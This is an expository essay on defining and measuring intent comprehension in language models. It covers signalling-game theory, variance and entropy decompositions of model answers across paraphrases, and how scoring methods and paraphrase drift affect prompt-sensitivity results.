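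The definition of intent comprehension already assumes that H(I|P) is zero, because τ gives each prompt a single intent. If some users who write "Could you tell me about France's capital?" want a name and others want a description, τ must assign the prompt to one of those intents or to a third. The remark therefore adds the condition that wording carries no noise, so H(P|I) is zero as well.

When both conditions hold, no two different prompts share an intent, so consistency holds trivially. A test with 12 intents and ten wordings of each contains 540 pairs of prompts that should get the same response distribution and 6,600 pairs that should get different ones. With one wording per intent, there are 66 pairs, all of which should get different response distributions.

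When wording reveals intent perfectly, consistency is trivial, but sensitivity still depends on what the model has learned. A model can fail on those 66 pairs, for instance by answering "Paris" to every prompt. A model that was not trained on the language of the prompts may do little better, even though each prompt fully reveals its intent to people who know that language.

### One-to-one, decodable and ambiguous wording

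| Wording | Intents per prompt | Prompts per intent | Consistency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | one | one | holds automatically | can fail |
| Decodable, with many phrasings | one | several | can fail | can fail |
| Ambiguous | several, for some prompts | usually several | undefined until a judge gives each prompt one intent | undefined until a judge gives each prompt one intent |

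Suppose every user in the invented population who wants A writes the same terse prompt, and every user who wants B writes the same polite one, so that wording is one-to-one with intent. Terse prompts still get 100-word responses, and the data show only that wanting B and being polite together add 120 words. In truth, wanting B adds 100 words and politeness adds 20, but the data would fit equally well if wanting B added all 120, if politeness added all 120, or if wanting B added 150 and politeness removed 30.

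All four pairs of values predict the same answers to prompts from users in this population, so the split makes no difference for them. It does matter for a polite A-asker, for whom the pairs predict answers of 120, 100, 220 and 70 words. When wording reveals intent perfectly, there is therefore no need to separate the two within the population, but its data also can't show how to separate them.

An experimenter could try to separate intent from tone by writing a polite request for A. This works only if something besides tone marks the request as one for A. If tone alone conveyed intent, a polite prompt would mean B by definition, so nobody could write a polite request for A.

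Researchers are better off when users can phrase the same intent in many ways and each prompt still reveals that intent. The content of each prompt shows what the user wants, while tone, length and grammar vary among users who want the same thing. If each style also occurs with each intent, researchers can compare different styles for the same intent and different intents in the same style. These comparisons depend on the variation that Kunievsky and Evans call noise.

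When wording is ambiguous, even an ideal model can't satisfy everyone. Suppose 70% of the people who send a certain prompt want A, 30% want B, and no single answer serves both. If the model gives the answer for A with probability a, the share of users who get what they want is

$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a$$

The share of users the model satisfies is largest at a = 1, when it always answers for A and satisfies 70%. More training can't raise this maximum, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to do better. If the model instead answers for A 70% of the time, to match the mix of users, it satisfies only 58% of them.

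*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless models the correct response as such a mixture, weighting each interpretation by its probability. The mixture accurately describes a group of writers who each answer the reading they have in mind. But a model that gets one attempt per user does better by always choosing the likelier reading. It can also avoid the 70% limit by covering both readings or asking which one the user meant.

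The mixture is also a problem for the definition. If a judge labels the 70/30 prompt as A because most of its senders want A, a model that hedges in proportion to that split will answer it differently from a prompt that clearly asks for A. The model then fails the consistency requirement because it took a real ambiguity into account.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that users routinely leave out details, to be brief or by accident, and that models often answer one reading of an ambiguous request without mentioning the others.

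A confident answer doesn't show that the prompt was clear. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film may seem certain even though the question is ambiguous. More capable models could give more of the valid answers to such questions, but the strongest model tested still fell well short of giving all of them.

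### What decodable wording guarantees

*A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) offers a theory of why models seem to understand prompts, which depends on how reliably a message reveals its writer's intention. In this theory, a writer has an intention, θ, and writes a message, x, to express it. Jiang calls a language *unambiguous* if each message reveals its intention with certainty, and *ε-ambiguous* if the probability of the true intention, given the message, is at least 1 − ε(x). He gives programming languages as an example of unambiguous languages. Each program performs one definite computation, so the intention can be decoded from the program even though many programs can do the same task.

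Jiang assumes a model that has learned the distribution of human text exactly. Given a prompt x, it produces a reply y with the probability that y follows x in human writing, averaged over the intentions that x could express. In an unambiguous language only the true intention θₓ remains in the average:

$$p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x, \theta_x)$$

Here q is the distribution of human text. Jiang concludes that such a model understands prompts perfectly, since it replies as people do when that intention lies behind the message. But the right-hand side still contains x, so if people in the training text gave longer replies to polite requests for A than to terse ones, the model will too. Decodable wording therefore doesn't guarantee consistency, even with perfect training.

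Jiang's simulation includes a case where wording reveals intent perfectly. He built artificial languages with six intentions and 18 letters. In the unambiguous version, each intention has three letters of its own, so one uses only a, b and c, the next only d, e and f, and so on. He trained a small model of about 21 million parameters on this text, gave it the beginnings of messages, and compared its continuations with the true probabilities. The gap was small for the unambiguous language and grew slightly when he let the intentions share letters.

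The letters reveal the intention perfectly, but the probability of each letter also depends on the one before it. Two prompts with the same intention can therefore have different correct continuations if one ends in a and the other in b. A model that learned this language without error would generally violate consistency.

Later in the paper, Jiang assumes that a reply depends only on the intention behind it, which depends only on the intention behind the prompt. The wording of the prompt then no longer appears in the formula, and consistency follows. But the assumption implies that people ignore how a request is worded when they reply to it, which isn't true of the clerk who reads a polite complaint.

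For ambiguous languages, Jiang proves that the model's probability for any reply differs by at most ε(x) from the reply's probability when people have the writer's intention in mind. The other intentions have a combined probability of at most ε(x), so they can't shift the average by more than that. For the 70/30 prompt, the bound is 0.3 if the writer wants A, but 0.7 if the writer wants B. Jiang argues that meaningful messages must have a small ε, since people could not communicate otherwise. That is plausible for conversation as a whole, but many users could still mean different things by a particular prompt.

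In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of perfect training. They define a prompt's ambiguity as 1 minus the probability of its most likely task. For the 70/30 prompt, that is 0.3 no matter who sends it. Their bound on the model's error is this ambiguity plus terms for training error that shrink as the amount of training text grows. They measure error against replies for the most likely task, so the bound doesn't cover how well the model serves the 30% of users who want something else.

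The training terms are too large to be informative about real models. One of them contains the vocabulary size raised to the power n + 2, where n is the maximum text length in tokens (the word pieces that models process). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of at most ten tokens, this term falls below 1 only after roughly 10²²⁵ tokens of training text, ignoring constants. The useful part of the result is that ambiguity remains even when the training error disappears.

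More text usually reduces ambiguity, but not always. According to Jiang, two independent messages with ambiguities ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined ambiguity of ε₁ε₂, or 9% if both are 30%. For two equally common intentions, Bayes' rule gives about 16%, so the product is an approximation that holds only when both values are small.

Jiao and colleagues criticise Jiang for ignoring that some tasks are more common than others. Suppose 90% of users want A and the rest want B. A message that lowers the probability of A to 70% is then evidence for B, and a second, equally strong message lowers it to 38%. B is now more likely, at 62%, and the ambiguity has risen from 30% to 38%. Jiao and colleagues prove that additional text doesn't increase ambiguity on average, but it can in individual cases like this one.

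### How senders and receivers come to share a code

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which signals with no built-in meaning could come to reveal the state of the world perfectly. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* sets out the game formally. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players get 1 point if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. For prompts, the state is the user's intent, the signal is the wording, and the act is the model's answer.

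A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In a *separating equilibrium*, each type of sender uses a different signal, while in a *pooling equilibrium* all types use the same one. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* illustrates these with wine. If Chianti, Riesling and Sylvaner each come in a distinctive bottle, buyers can tell them apart, but not if all three come in the same bottle. In *partial pooling*, only some types share a signal. If two of three equally common types share a signal, the receiver can choose correctly at most two thirds of the time. The 70/30 prompt is a pooled signal of this kind.

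Pooling also shows that revealing intent and carrying no noise are separate conditions. If everyone sends the same prompt whatever they want, H(P|I) is zero, but the prompt reveals nothing about their intent.

With three states and three signals, Lewis's game has six perfect codes, all equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) describes this freedom of choice as typical of theories that explain something by convention. Wording can therefore reveal intent perfectly only to a receiver who uses the sender's code. If one model responds to "briefly" with a sentence and another responds with a page, the same prompt will mislead one of them.

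Lewis's players want the same outcome. When interests conflict, a signal may have to be costly to be informative. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, describes an employer who can't tell workers with a productivity of 1 from those with a productivity of 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. If y* is 1.5, less productive workers would keep only 0.5 after paying for the education, so they skip it and earn 1. More productive workers get it because they would keep 1.25. Education then reveals productivity perfectly, and the employer's beliefs about who gets it are correct.

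Any y* between 1 and 2 gives this result. Spence calls the employer's perfect predictions "special", because they depend partly on education costing less for more productive workers. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. Even with the costs in his example, the employer remains uncertain in some equilibria.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a sender who knows the exact value of some quantity and a receiver whose preferences may differ from the sender's. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which range the value falls in, and signalling is more informative when their preferences are more similar. A user who wants 400 words from a model that tends to write too little might ask for "a very detailed answer". If many users exaggerate this way, a model that learns from them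 may discount the phrase, which then covers a wide range of desired lengths.

Most users want the model to infer their intent correctly, so Lewis's game usually describes them better than Spence's. The main exception is someone who wants help that the model would refuse. That person has a reason to imitate the wording of permitted requests, and words such as "please" are equally easy for everyone to write. Getting better at writing prompts would not make this person's wording more revealing, because they are trying to hide their intent.

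### What a noise-free evaluation needs

Even when wording reveals intent perfectly, measurement can add noise. An exact test of intent comprehension would also need a correct intent map, error-free scoring and known response distributions.

A mistake in the intent map can make a perfect model look bad. If the judge groups together two prompts with different intents, the model appears inconsistent when it rightly answers them differently. The model can also appear insensitive to intent, because it treats two prompts with the same intent alike when the judge has separated them.

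Kunievsky and Evans had two people check 200 of their paraphrases against the original prompts. One judged that 95% preserved the intent and the other 91%, and they disagreed on 22. These rates are good for estimating averages, but the exact definition covers every pair of prompts, so one bad paraphrase is enough to make a perfect model fail. If each paraphrase independently has a 95% chance of preserving the intent, about 40% of sets of ten contain at least one that does not. If the chance is 91%, about 61% do.

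The same two people checked the program that extracted numbers from the models' answers, and judged 94% and 91% of the extractions correct. They mostly disagreed about answers that gave a range, such as "around 5–10", or that broke off at the length limit. If scoring depends only on the answer, scoring errors can hide differences between prompts but can't create them. If it also depends on the prompt, for example if a grader is more lenient when the user is polite, identical answers can receive different scores and a consistent model can fail the test.

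Response distributions are hard to know exactly from samples. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering "yes" to each of two prompts, and a researcher collects 25 answers to each, the number that Kunievsky and Evans aimed for. The observed shares of "yes" answers will differ by at least 16 percentage points about a third of the time. Kunievsky and Evans use a statistical model that allows for this sampling error, which improves their estimates but can't prove that two distributions are equal.

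Unlimited sampling or access to the model's exact probabilities would solve the problem. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If the answer is a single digit, a researcher with access to these probabilities needs only those of the possible first tokens and of the model stopping after each one. This approach is impractical for a letter of condolence because there are far too many possible letters to add up their probabilities.

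### Commands and formal specifications

Some kinds of wording reveal intent almost perfectly. If an application accepts only commands such as "capital(France)", with one permitted spelling for each country, wording and intent correspond one-to-one. A query in SQL, a formal language for requesting data from a database, is also decodable, but the same request can be written in many ways. Tang and colleagues treat differently written queries as equivalent when they return the same requested information. Checking this on one database may not be enough, because two queries can return the same rows from that database but different rows from another.

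A formal command specifies one operation, but its author may have wanted a different one. Jiang points out that a program with a bug still carries out one definite action. H(I|P) is zero if intent means the computation the program specifies, but not if it means what the programmer wanted, because people with different goals could write the same faulty program. For example, "capital(Austria)" is a clear request for the capital of Austria, but the user who typed it may have been thinking of Australia.

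Formal commands also don't cover most of what people ask language models for. No command format has a separate entry for each letter of condolence someone might want, for example. An interface can translate users' ordinary sentences into SQL, but the translator then has to work out the intent.

Researchers can get a correct intent map more easily when a system's rules are fully known. Kunievsky and Evans say the test closest to theirs is by Vafa and colleagues (2024), which uses sequences governed by a known automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. Two sequences should allow the same continuations exactly when they lead to the same state. Because the automaton determines the state, nobody has to judge whether two inputs mean the same thing. But it determines only which continuations are allowed, not how likely each should be, so the test doesn't carry over to open-ended requests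 with many acceptable answers.

### When the model's output defines intent

In one remark, Kunievsky and Evans say that two prompts have the same intent if they reliably produce the same output distribution from the model. Taken literally, this makes sensitivity true by definition, because prompts with different intents could never produce the same outputs. If "if" means "if and only if", as it usually does in a definition, consistency is also true by definition. A model that always answers "Paris" would then satisfy both, because all prompts would share one intent. So would a model whose output changes with every added comma, because each rewording would count as a new intent.

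The same remark also contains a better idea, that intent is what the user wants the model to say. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of one prompt that asks for 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and another that asks for 1 if a number drawn between −1 and 1 is positive and 0 if it is negative. Both call for an even split between 1 and 0, so in this sense they have the same intent. Suppose a model answers 1 to the coin prompt 80% of the time and to the other prompt 50% of the time. The model is inconsistent if intent is defined by the outputs the user wants, but if it is defined by the outputs the model gives, the prompts merely have different intents and the test detects no fault.

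The evaluator version avoids circularity as long as the evaluator labels the prompts without seeing the tested model's answers. The result then depends on the evaluator. This matters most when the evaluator is a language model, because it may tend to interpret prompts the same way the tested model does.

Under the evaluator version, a model can fail sensitivity even when it answers correctly. Most people would say that "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is home to the Louvre?" express different intents, so a model that correctly answers "Paris" to both fails. Defining intent by the wanted output avoids this problem. Evaluators can also avoid it by testing only requests whose correct answers differ, or by grouping requests that have the same correct answer.

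Tang and colleagues group clarifications of an ambiguous question by their answers, treating those with the same answer as equivalent. A valid clarification must have exactly one answer, which must also be valid for the original question. They prove that each valid answer then corresponds to exactly one group, provided that every answer has at least one clarification. The groups depend on the correct answers rather than the model's output, so the definition isn't circular. But the method needs questions with correct answers, and it would merge readings about two different films if the same actor had voiced the snake in both.

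### Whether there is a finished intent to reveal

Both conditions for perfect revelation assume that users have a definite intent before they write. This fits Paul Grice's 1957 argument that what a speaker means depends on what they intend the audience to recognise. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) applies a similar idea to ambiguous words. If a speaker mentions a bat, her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. On this view, intent exists but the words don't always determine it, so an intent map based only on the prompt will sometimes be wrong.

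In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine argued that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers of a language are disposed to say and still give conflicting translations, with no further fact to make one of them right. This bears directly on Kunievsky and Evans's experiments, which produce paraphrases by translating prompts through other languages and back into English. If Quine is right, there may be no true intent map for the exact definition to refer to. The evaluator version would still work, since it needs only a judge whose decisions are recorded. The 22 disagreements between the two annotators aren't much evidence for Quine's view, because people also disagree when one of them has made a mistake.

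Psychologists have found that some preferences take shape only when people have to express them. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but set a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Which bet people seemed to prefer depended on how the experimenters asked. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for weekend trip ideas may have no budget in mind until they start describing the trip. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that users often revise a request several times before it is clear, and leave how intent develops during a conversation to future work.

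If putting a request into words changes what the user wants, the causal diagram needs an arrow from articulation to intent. Back-door adjustment for intent then violates the rule against adjusting for an effect of the supposed cause. Comparing wordings among people with the same final intent would miss any effect that wording has by changing intent. The problem is probably small for someone who wants to know the capital of France and larger for someone planning a trip. Experimenters who write the prompts and assign the intents avoid it, because no user's mind can change during the experiment. Their results then describe how models respond to intents that may be more definite than those of many real users.

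## Experiments that rephrase the same request

After fixing the intents, an experimenter writes several prompts for each one and measures how much the model's answers depend on which prompt it receives. A *paraphrase set* is a group of prompts that a judge considers to express the same intent in different words. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* summarizes the comparison in three numbers: the effect of changing the intent, the effect of changing the wording, and the variation that remains across repeated runs of the same prompt.

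### Splitting the variance of answers

Suppose each answer has a numerical score, such as its length or an estimate it contains. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation gives a standardised score ṽ, whose variance is 1. With I for the intent and p for the prompt, the three numbers are

$$IS = \mathrm{Var}_I\big(E[\tilde v \mid I]\big)$$

$$AS = E_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[\tilde v \mid p])\big]$$

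$$MU = E_I\big[E_{p \mid I}(\mathrm{Var}(\tilde v \mid p))\big]$$

Three measures divide the total variance of the answers into shares that add up to 1. *Intent sensitivity* (IS) is the share from variance between the average answers to different intents. *Articulation sensitivity* (AS) is the share from variance between the average answers to different wordings of one intent, averaged over all intents. *Residual uncertainty* (MU), which Kunievsky and Evans call model uncertainty, is the share from variance among repeated answers to the same prompt, averaged over all prompts.

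A high MU is a fault when the question is "What is 1+1?" but not when it is "Tell me a random joke". Kunievsky and Evans therefore also define a *meaningful variability share* (MVS), which leaves MU out, and an *intent comprehension index* (ICI), which brings it back in:

$$MVS = \frac{IS}{IS+AS} \qquad\qquad ICI = \frac{2 \cdot MVS \cdot IS}{MVS + IS}$$

The ICI is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS, so it is high only if both are high. A model scores high if intent explains much of the variance in its answers and wording explains little.

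Suppose repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 50 words in the invented population of A-askers and B-askers, and a test contains equal numbers of terse and polite prompts for each intent. Answers average 110 words for A and 210 for B, each 50 words from the overall average, so intent contributes a variance of 50² = 2,500. Average lengths for terse and polite prompts are each 10 words from the average for their intent, so wording contributes 10² = 100. Variation between repeated answers to the same prompt contributes another 2,500. IS is therefore 49%, AS 2% and MU 49%, while MVS is 96% and ICI is 0.65.

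### How the mix of prompts changes the score

The same model would get a different MVS if the test used another mix of wordings:

| Wordings in the test | Variance from intent | Variance from wording | MVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| half terse, half polite for each intent | 2,500 | 100 | 96% |
| A 80% terse, B 80% polite | 3,136 | 64 | 98% |
| A always terse, B always polite | 3,600 | 0 | 100% |

Politeness adds 20 words in every row, but the formula attributes more of that effect to intent as polite prompts become more concentrated among B-askers. The model gets a perfect score in the one case where we can't tell from the data whether it reacts to wording at all. An MVS calculated from users' own prompts could therefore make a model look better than it is. Kunievsky and Evans avoid this problem by pairing every wording with every intent.

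MVS also depends on the range of intents. If B-askers got only 20 more words than A-askers, instead of 100, intent and wording would contribute equally in the balanced test and MVS would be 50%, even though the model would react to politeness exactly as before. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Sampling noise and categorical answers

A simple way to estimate AS is to average the answers to each prompt and measure how much the averages vary. But averages based on a few answers differ partly by chance, and this method counts those differences as effects of wording. In the invented example, an average of 25 answers has an error variance of 2,500/25 = 100, which is as large as the true variance from wording, so the simple estimate would be roughly twice the true value.

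Kunievsky and Evans instead fit a *nested random-effects model*:

$$y_{ipk} = \mu + u_i + v_{ip} + \varepsilon_{ipk}$$

Here y is the k-th answer to prompt p for intent i, and μ is the overall average. The intent shifts the answer by u, the prompt shifts it further by v, and ε is the variation between repeated answers. This model treats u, v and ε as random draws and estimates their variances together, so noise in the averages does not inflate the estimated effect of wording. Dividing each variance by the total gives IS, AS and MU.

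Variance has no clear meaning when the answers are categories, such as the holiday destinations that a travel chatbot recommends. For such cases Kunievsky and Evans replace it with entropy. If V is the category of the answer and P the prompt, then

$$IS = \frac{H(V) - H(V \mid I)}{H(V)}, \quad AS = \frac{H(V \mid I) - H(V \mid I, P)}{H(V)}, \quad MU = \frac{H(V \mid I, P)}{H(V)}$$

IS is the share of uncertainty about the answer that disappears when we learn the intent, and AS is the further share that disappears when we learn the exact prompt.

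They calculate these entropies directly from the observed frequencies, with no correction for small samples. Small samples make answers look more predictable than they are. This lowers H(V|I,P) most, because it is calculated from only 25 answers at a time, so AS comes out too high. By a standard approximation, the excess is about 0.03 bits for a yes-or-no answer and 0.10 bits for a five-point rating if the model uses every option. The total uncertainty is at most 1 bit in the first case and 2.3 bits in the second, so the bias is modest but could matter when AS is small.

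### An experiment with five open models

For their main experiment, Kunievsky and Evans used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write questions about transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question calls for a rough numerical estimate and has a blank that can be filled in 12 ways, which serve as the 12 intents. One question is how much fibre a serving of a certain food contains, where the food could be black beans, oatmeal or avocado, for example. Each question has ten paraphrases. The researchers prompted three of Meta's Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two of Google's Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion, for 25 answers to every combination of intent and paraphrase.

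The main text can be read as giving 24 questions in total, which would mean 72,000 answers per model. The appendix describes 24 questions for each of the five domains, which would mean 360,000 per model. The researchers collected 1,772,492 answers, or about 354,500 per model, so the appendix must be right.

Intent explained about 20% of the variance for the two small Llama models and about 50% for the three larger models. Gemma 12B did about as well as Llama 70B, so size was not decisive. The larger models also had higher AS and lower MVS than the small ones. Across all five models, IS averaged 0.385, AS 0.157 and MU 0.458. Wording mattered more in social planning than in health, transportation or personal finance.

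Three individual questions show how different the results can be:

| Question | Model | IS | AS | MU | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a bridge per hour | Llama 3B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Average daily waiting time | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Monthly hours a city department spends on a task | Gemma 27B | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The bicycle question varied the time, such as mornings, weekends or schooldays, but Llama 3B gave nearly the same wide spread of answers for all of them. The waiting-time question varied what people were waiting for, such as public transport, parcels or medical appointments, and Llama 70B gave clearly different estimates for each. The third case involves a department that handles social planning, and one of the intents is the time it spends coordinating events. Some paraphrases of this intent drew estimates of around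 40 hours, others 60 to 80, and others mostly above 100.

The small models' higher MVS doesn't mean that they understand intent better. Kunievsky and Evans point out that a model whose answers hardly change with intent can have a high MVS because wording hardly changes them either. Random variation alone can't explain the difference between small and large models, because extra noise in the answers shrinks IS and AS in the same proportion and leaves MVS unchanged. Kunievsky and Evans suggest that larger models respond more to all of the prompt's text, whether or not it carries intent.

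A smaller experiment used the entropy version. The same five models read 12 invented loan applications and decided whether to approve each loan, or rated its risk from 1 to 5. The small Llama models often gave different decisions when given exactly the same prompt again. The Gemma models responded mainly to the applicant's profile. Llama 70B also responded strongly to the profile, but some paraphrases of the bank's instructions noticeably shifted its decisions about the same applicant. Kunievsky and Evans suggest that ratings are more sensitive to wording than approvals because neighbouring ratings, such as 3 and 4, are easy to confuse. The small-sample bias is also larger for ratings, which may explain part of any difference.

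### Whether the paraphrases kept their meaning

All of these figures depend on the paraphrases. GPT-4.1 translated each question into two other languages in turn and then back into English. At least one of the two was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, because their structures differ so much from English. GPT-4.1 then checked whether the result had the same meaning and grammatical perspective as the original. The researchers produced 500 paraphrases of each question this way and kept the ten that were furthest apart according to *sentence embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning.

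The two annotators approved 95% and 91% of the paraphrases, but Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.16. Kunievsky and Evans attribute the low κ to how rarely either annotator objected, and κ does tend to be low in such cases. Still, one annotator objected to 10 paraphrases and the other to 18, and they shared only three objections, when chance alone would have produced about one. The check therefore gives a reasonable idea of how often people object to the paraphrases, but not of which paraphrases are bad.

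Choosing the most diverse paraphrases could select more that have drifted in meaning. Embeddings place sentences with similar meanings close together, so a paraphrase that has drifted tends to lie further from the others and is more likely to be among the final ten. If 25 of the 500 had drifted, a random choice of ten would include one about half the time or less, while a choice by distance could include several. Kunievsky and Evans chose diverse paraphrases to avoid near-duplicates, which would make AS depend on which paraphrases happened to be in the pool. They do not say whether the annotators' sample came from the final sets or the larger pool.

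*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses stricter instructions, which require each paraphrase to keep the same constraints, numbers, names and requirements, with nothing added or removed. This should reduce drift, although a model still has to follow the instructions, and the paraphrases may cover less of the variety in how people write.

Some of the original questions are also hard to paraphrase because they make little sense. One asks how many meals a household prepares "using" weekdays, holidays or busy days. A translator has to guess what this means, and the guess may differ between translations. Similarly, if one paraphrase of the event-coordination question suggested a single employee's hours and another the whole department's, a model that read both correctly would give very different estimates.

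Even rare drift can have a large effect. Suppose that in the balanced A/B test, one in 20 of the prompts labelled A actually asks for B, and vice versa. The variance attributed to wording rises from 100 to 575, and MVS falls from 96% to 78%, although the model behaves as before. Most drift is probably milder than swapping one intent for another, so this example shows the mechanism rather than the likely size of the effect.

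Kunievsky and Evans argue that drift may change the absolute figures but is unlikely to explain the differences between models, because every model received the same paraphrases. But the same paraphrases can affect models differently. Drift would add nothing to the AS of a model that wrote 160 words whatever the intent. A model that tracks intent closely, however, would answer the mislabelled prompts differently and so appear sensitive to wording. Drift could therefore partly explain why the models with higher IS also had higher AS. Researchers could test this by repeating the analysis using only paraphrases that several people had approved.

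### What the averages leave out

AS compares only average answers. If a model always estimates 100 for one wording, but 50 half the time and 150 half the time for another, the averages are equal and AS is zero. The entropy version would detect this difference. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that they look only at means and variances, which they consider a practical compromise.

Their data cleaning also removes some reactions to wording. They dropped answers more than three standard deviations from the average for the intent, which could include extreme reactions to a particular paraphrase. They also discarded answers without a definite number and asked again. If an unclear paraphrase led a model to ask what the user meant, they would have discarded that reply.

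Two robustness checks give different values for AS, so its size is uncertain. When the researchers varied the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 25, average AS stayed between 0.157 and 0.159. When they assumed different distributions for the random variation, it was between 0.262 and 0.268. One of these was the normal distribution, which the main analysis also uses, but AS was 0.266 in the check and 0.157 in the main analysis. Kunievsky and Evans do not explain the difference. Intent explains about two and a half times as much variance as wording at the lower value of AS, and about one and a half times as much at the higher value.

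### Whether wording should matter at all

Kunievsky and Evans write that AS should ideally be zero, though they allow some tolerance in practice. This is reasonable for most of their questions, since the amount of fibre in a serving of black beans doesn't depend on how someone asks. In other cases, wording is fair evidence about the person asking. Someone who writes "myocardial infarction" probably knows more medicine than someone who writes "heart attack", and may want a more technical explanation. A hurried fragment may mean the user needs a quick answer, and a formal request for a letter may mean the letter should be formal too.

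Whether these cases count against the target of zero depends on how broadly we define intent. If intent covers only the information the user wants, the two medical questions share an intent, and a more technical reply to the first one adds to AS. If intent also covers the level and tone of the reply, the questions have different intents, and the more technical reply adds to IS instead. Kunievsky and Evans describe intent as what the user wants the model to say, which seems closer to the broad definition because users generally want replies they can follow. Their paraphrase test uses a narrower definition, since it treats rewordings of a question as equivalent.

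If intent were defined so broadly that every change of tone counted as a change of intent, AS would be zero for any model. This is another reason to settle the intent map in advance.

Cues can also mislead. A doctor writing in a second language may use simple words and still want a technical answer. Kunievsky and Evans raise this as a fairness concern, because people who differ in dialect, education or fluency may get different answers to the same request.

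Researchers can score different parts of an answer separately. For a medical question, they might expect AS to be close to zero for the recommended dose but allow the reading level to vary with the user's vocabulary. In the loan experiment, the model was instructed to use only the information provided, so a faithful paraphrase of the instructions should not change who gets a loan.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

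Early studies reported very large effects. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes in punctuation, spacing and capitalisation could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *POSIX* (2024) proposed an index for comparing how sensitive models are to rewordings that keep the intent, on the grounds that standard benchmarks and announcements of new models mostly ignored this sensitivity.

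Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many benchmarks look for an answer in an exact format, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. If a new instruction changes how the model phrases a correct answer, these methods may mark it wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. Judging answers this way reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates from 28 percentage points to half a point on a set of school science questions. The scoring method made little difference for mathematics problems, where conventional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions.

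But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as when a new template makes a model lose five correct answers and gain five others. When Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under 12 templates, the verdict changed at least once for 27% of the questions. For a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. Unlike overall accuracy, AS would reflect them if the score recorded whether each answer was correct, an option that Kunievsky and Evans describe in an appendix.

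The wording of the answer options can matter too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each multiple-choice option by the most probable of several phrasings instead of a single one. This narrowed the performance gaps under study by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the school science questions and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on a sentence-completion test. The change is small, but it suggests that some measured differences come from how answers are phrased rather than what models know.

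Scoring can't explain every effect of wording, however. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers with an exact number of words, which a simple program can check. They varied the wording of the instruction but kept the task, target length and program the same. Across 11 models, 49% of answers had the right length after "Answer using exactly N words", compared with 37% after "Your answer should have no length other than N words". All five human annotators judged that both instructions require exactly N words, so a difference in meaning is unlikely to explain the gap either.

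Negative wording was only part of the problem. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain instruction. In a comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence and making a few other changes in phrasing lowered success from 55% to 37%. But when the models had to produce data in a strict format, an instruction phrased with "avoid" worked better than the positive one.

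Zhan and colleagues also asked models to use a given keyword exactly once. Across six models, success fell from 77% with a positive instruction to 44% with one phrased as avoidance, mostly because the models left the keyword out. They may have treated the instruction as a warning against the word itself. When the models were asked for an answer of 8 to 12 words, which leaves more room for error, success fell only from 89% to 81%.

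These effects can change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction for an exact word count but fifth with "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Almost a quarter of model pairs reversed order. The models date from 2026 or shortly before, but GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, and every answer was limited to 120 tokens. A model that can draft an answer and count the words before replying might be less sensitive to wording. The constraints tested were also unusually easy to break by a single word.

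### Larger models and smaller changes of wording

In the experiment by Kunievsky and Evans, larger models had higher AS. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models on multiple-choice questions and found instead that larger models were less sensitive to changes in the prompt template. Models that had received further training on instructions were also less sensitive, as were models that saw a few worked examples first. Qin and colleagues measured changes in how strongly combinations of words in a question influenced the model's answer, not changes in the answer itself.

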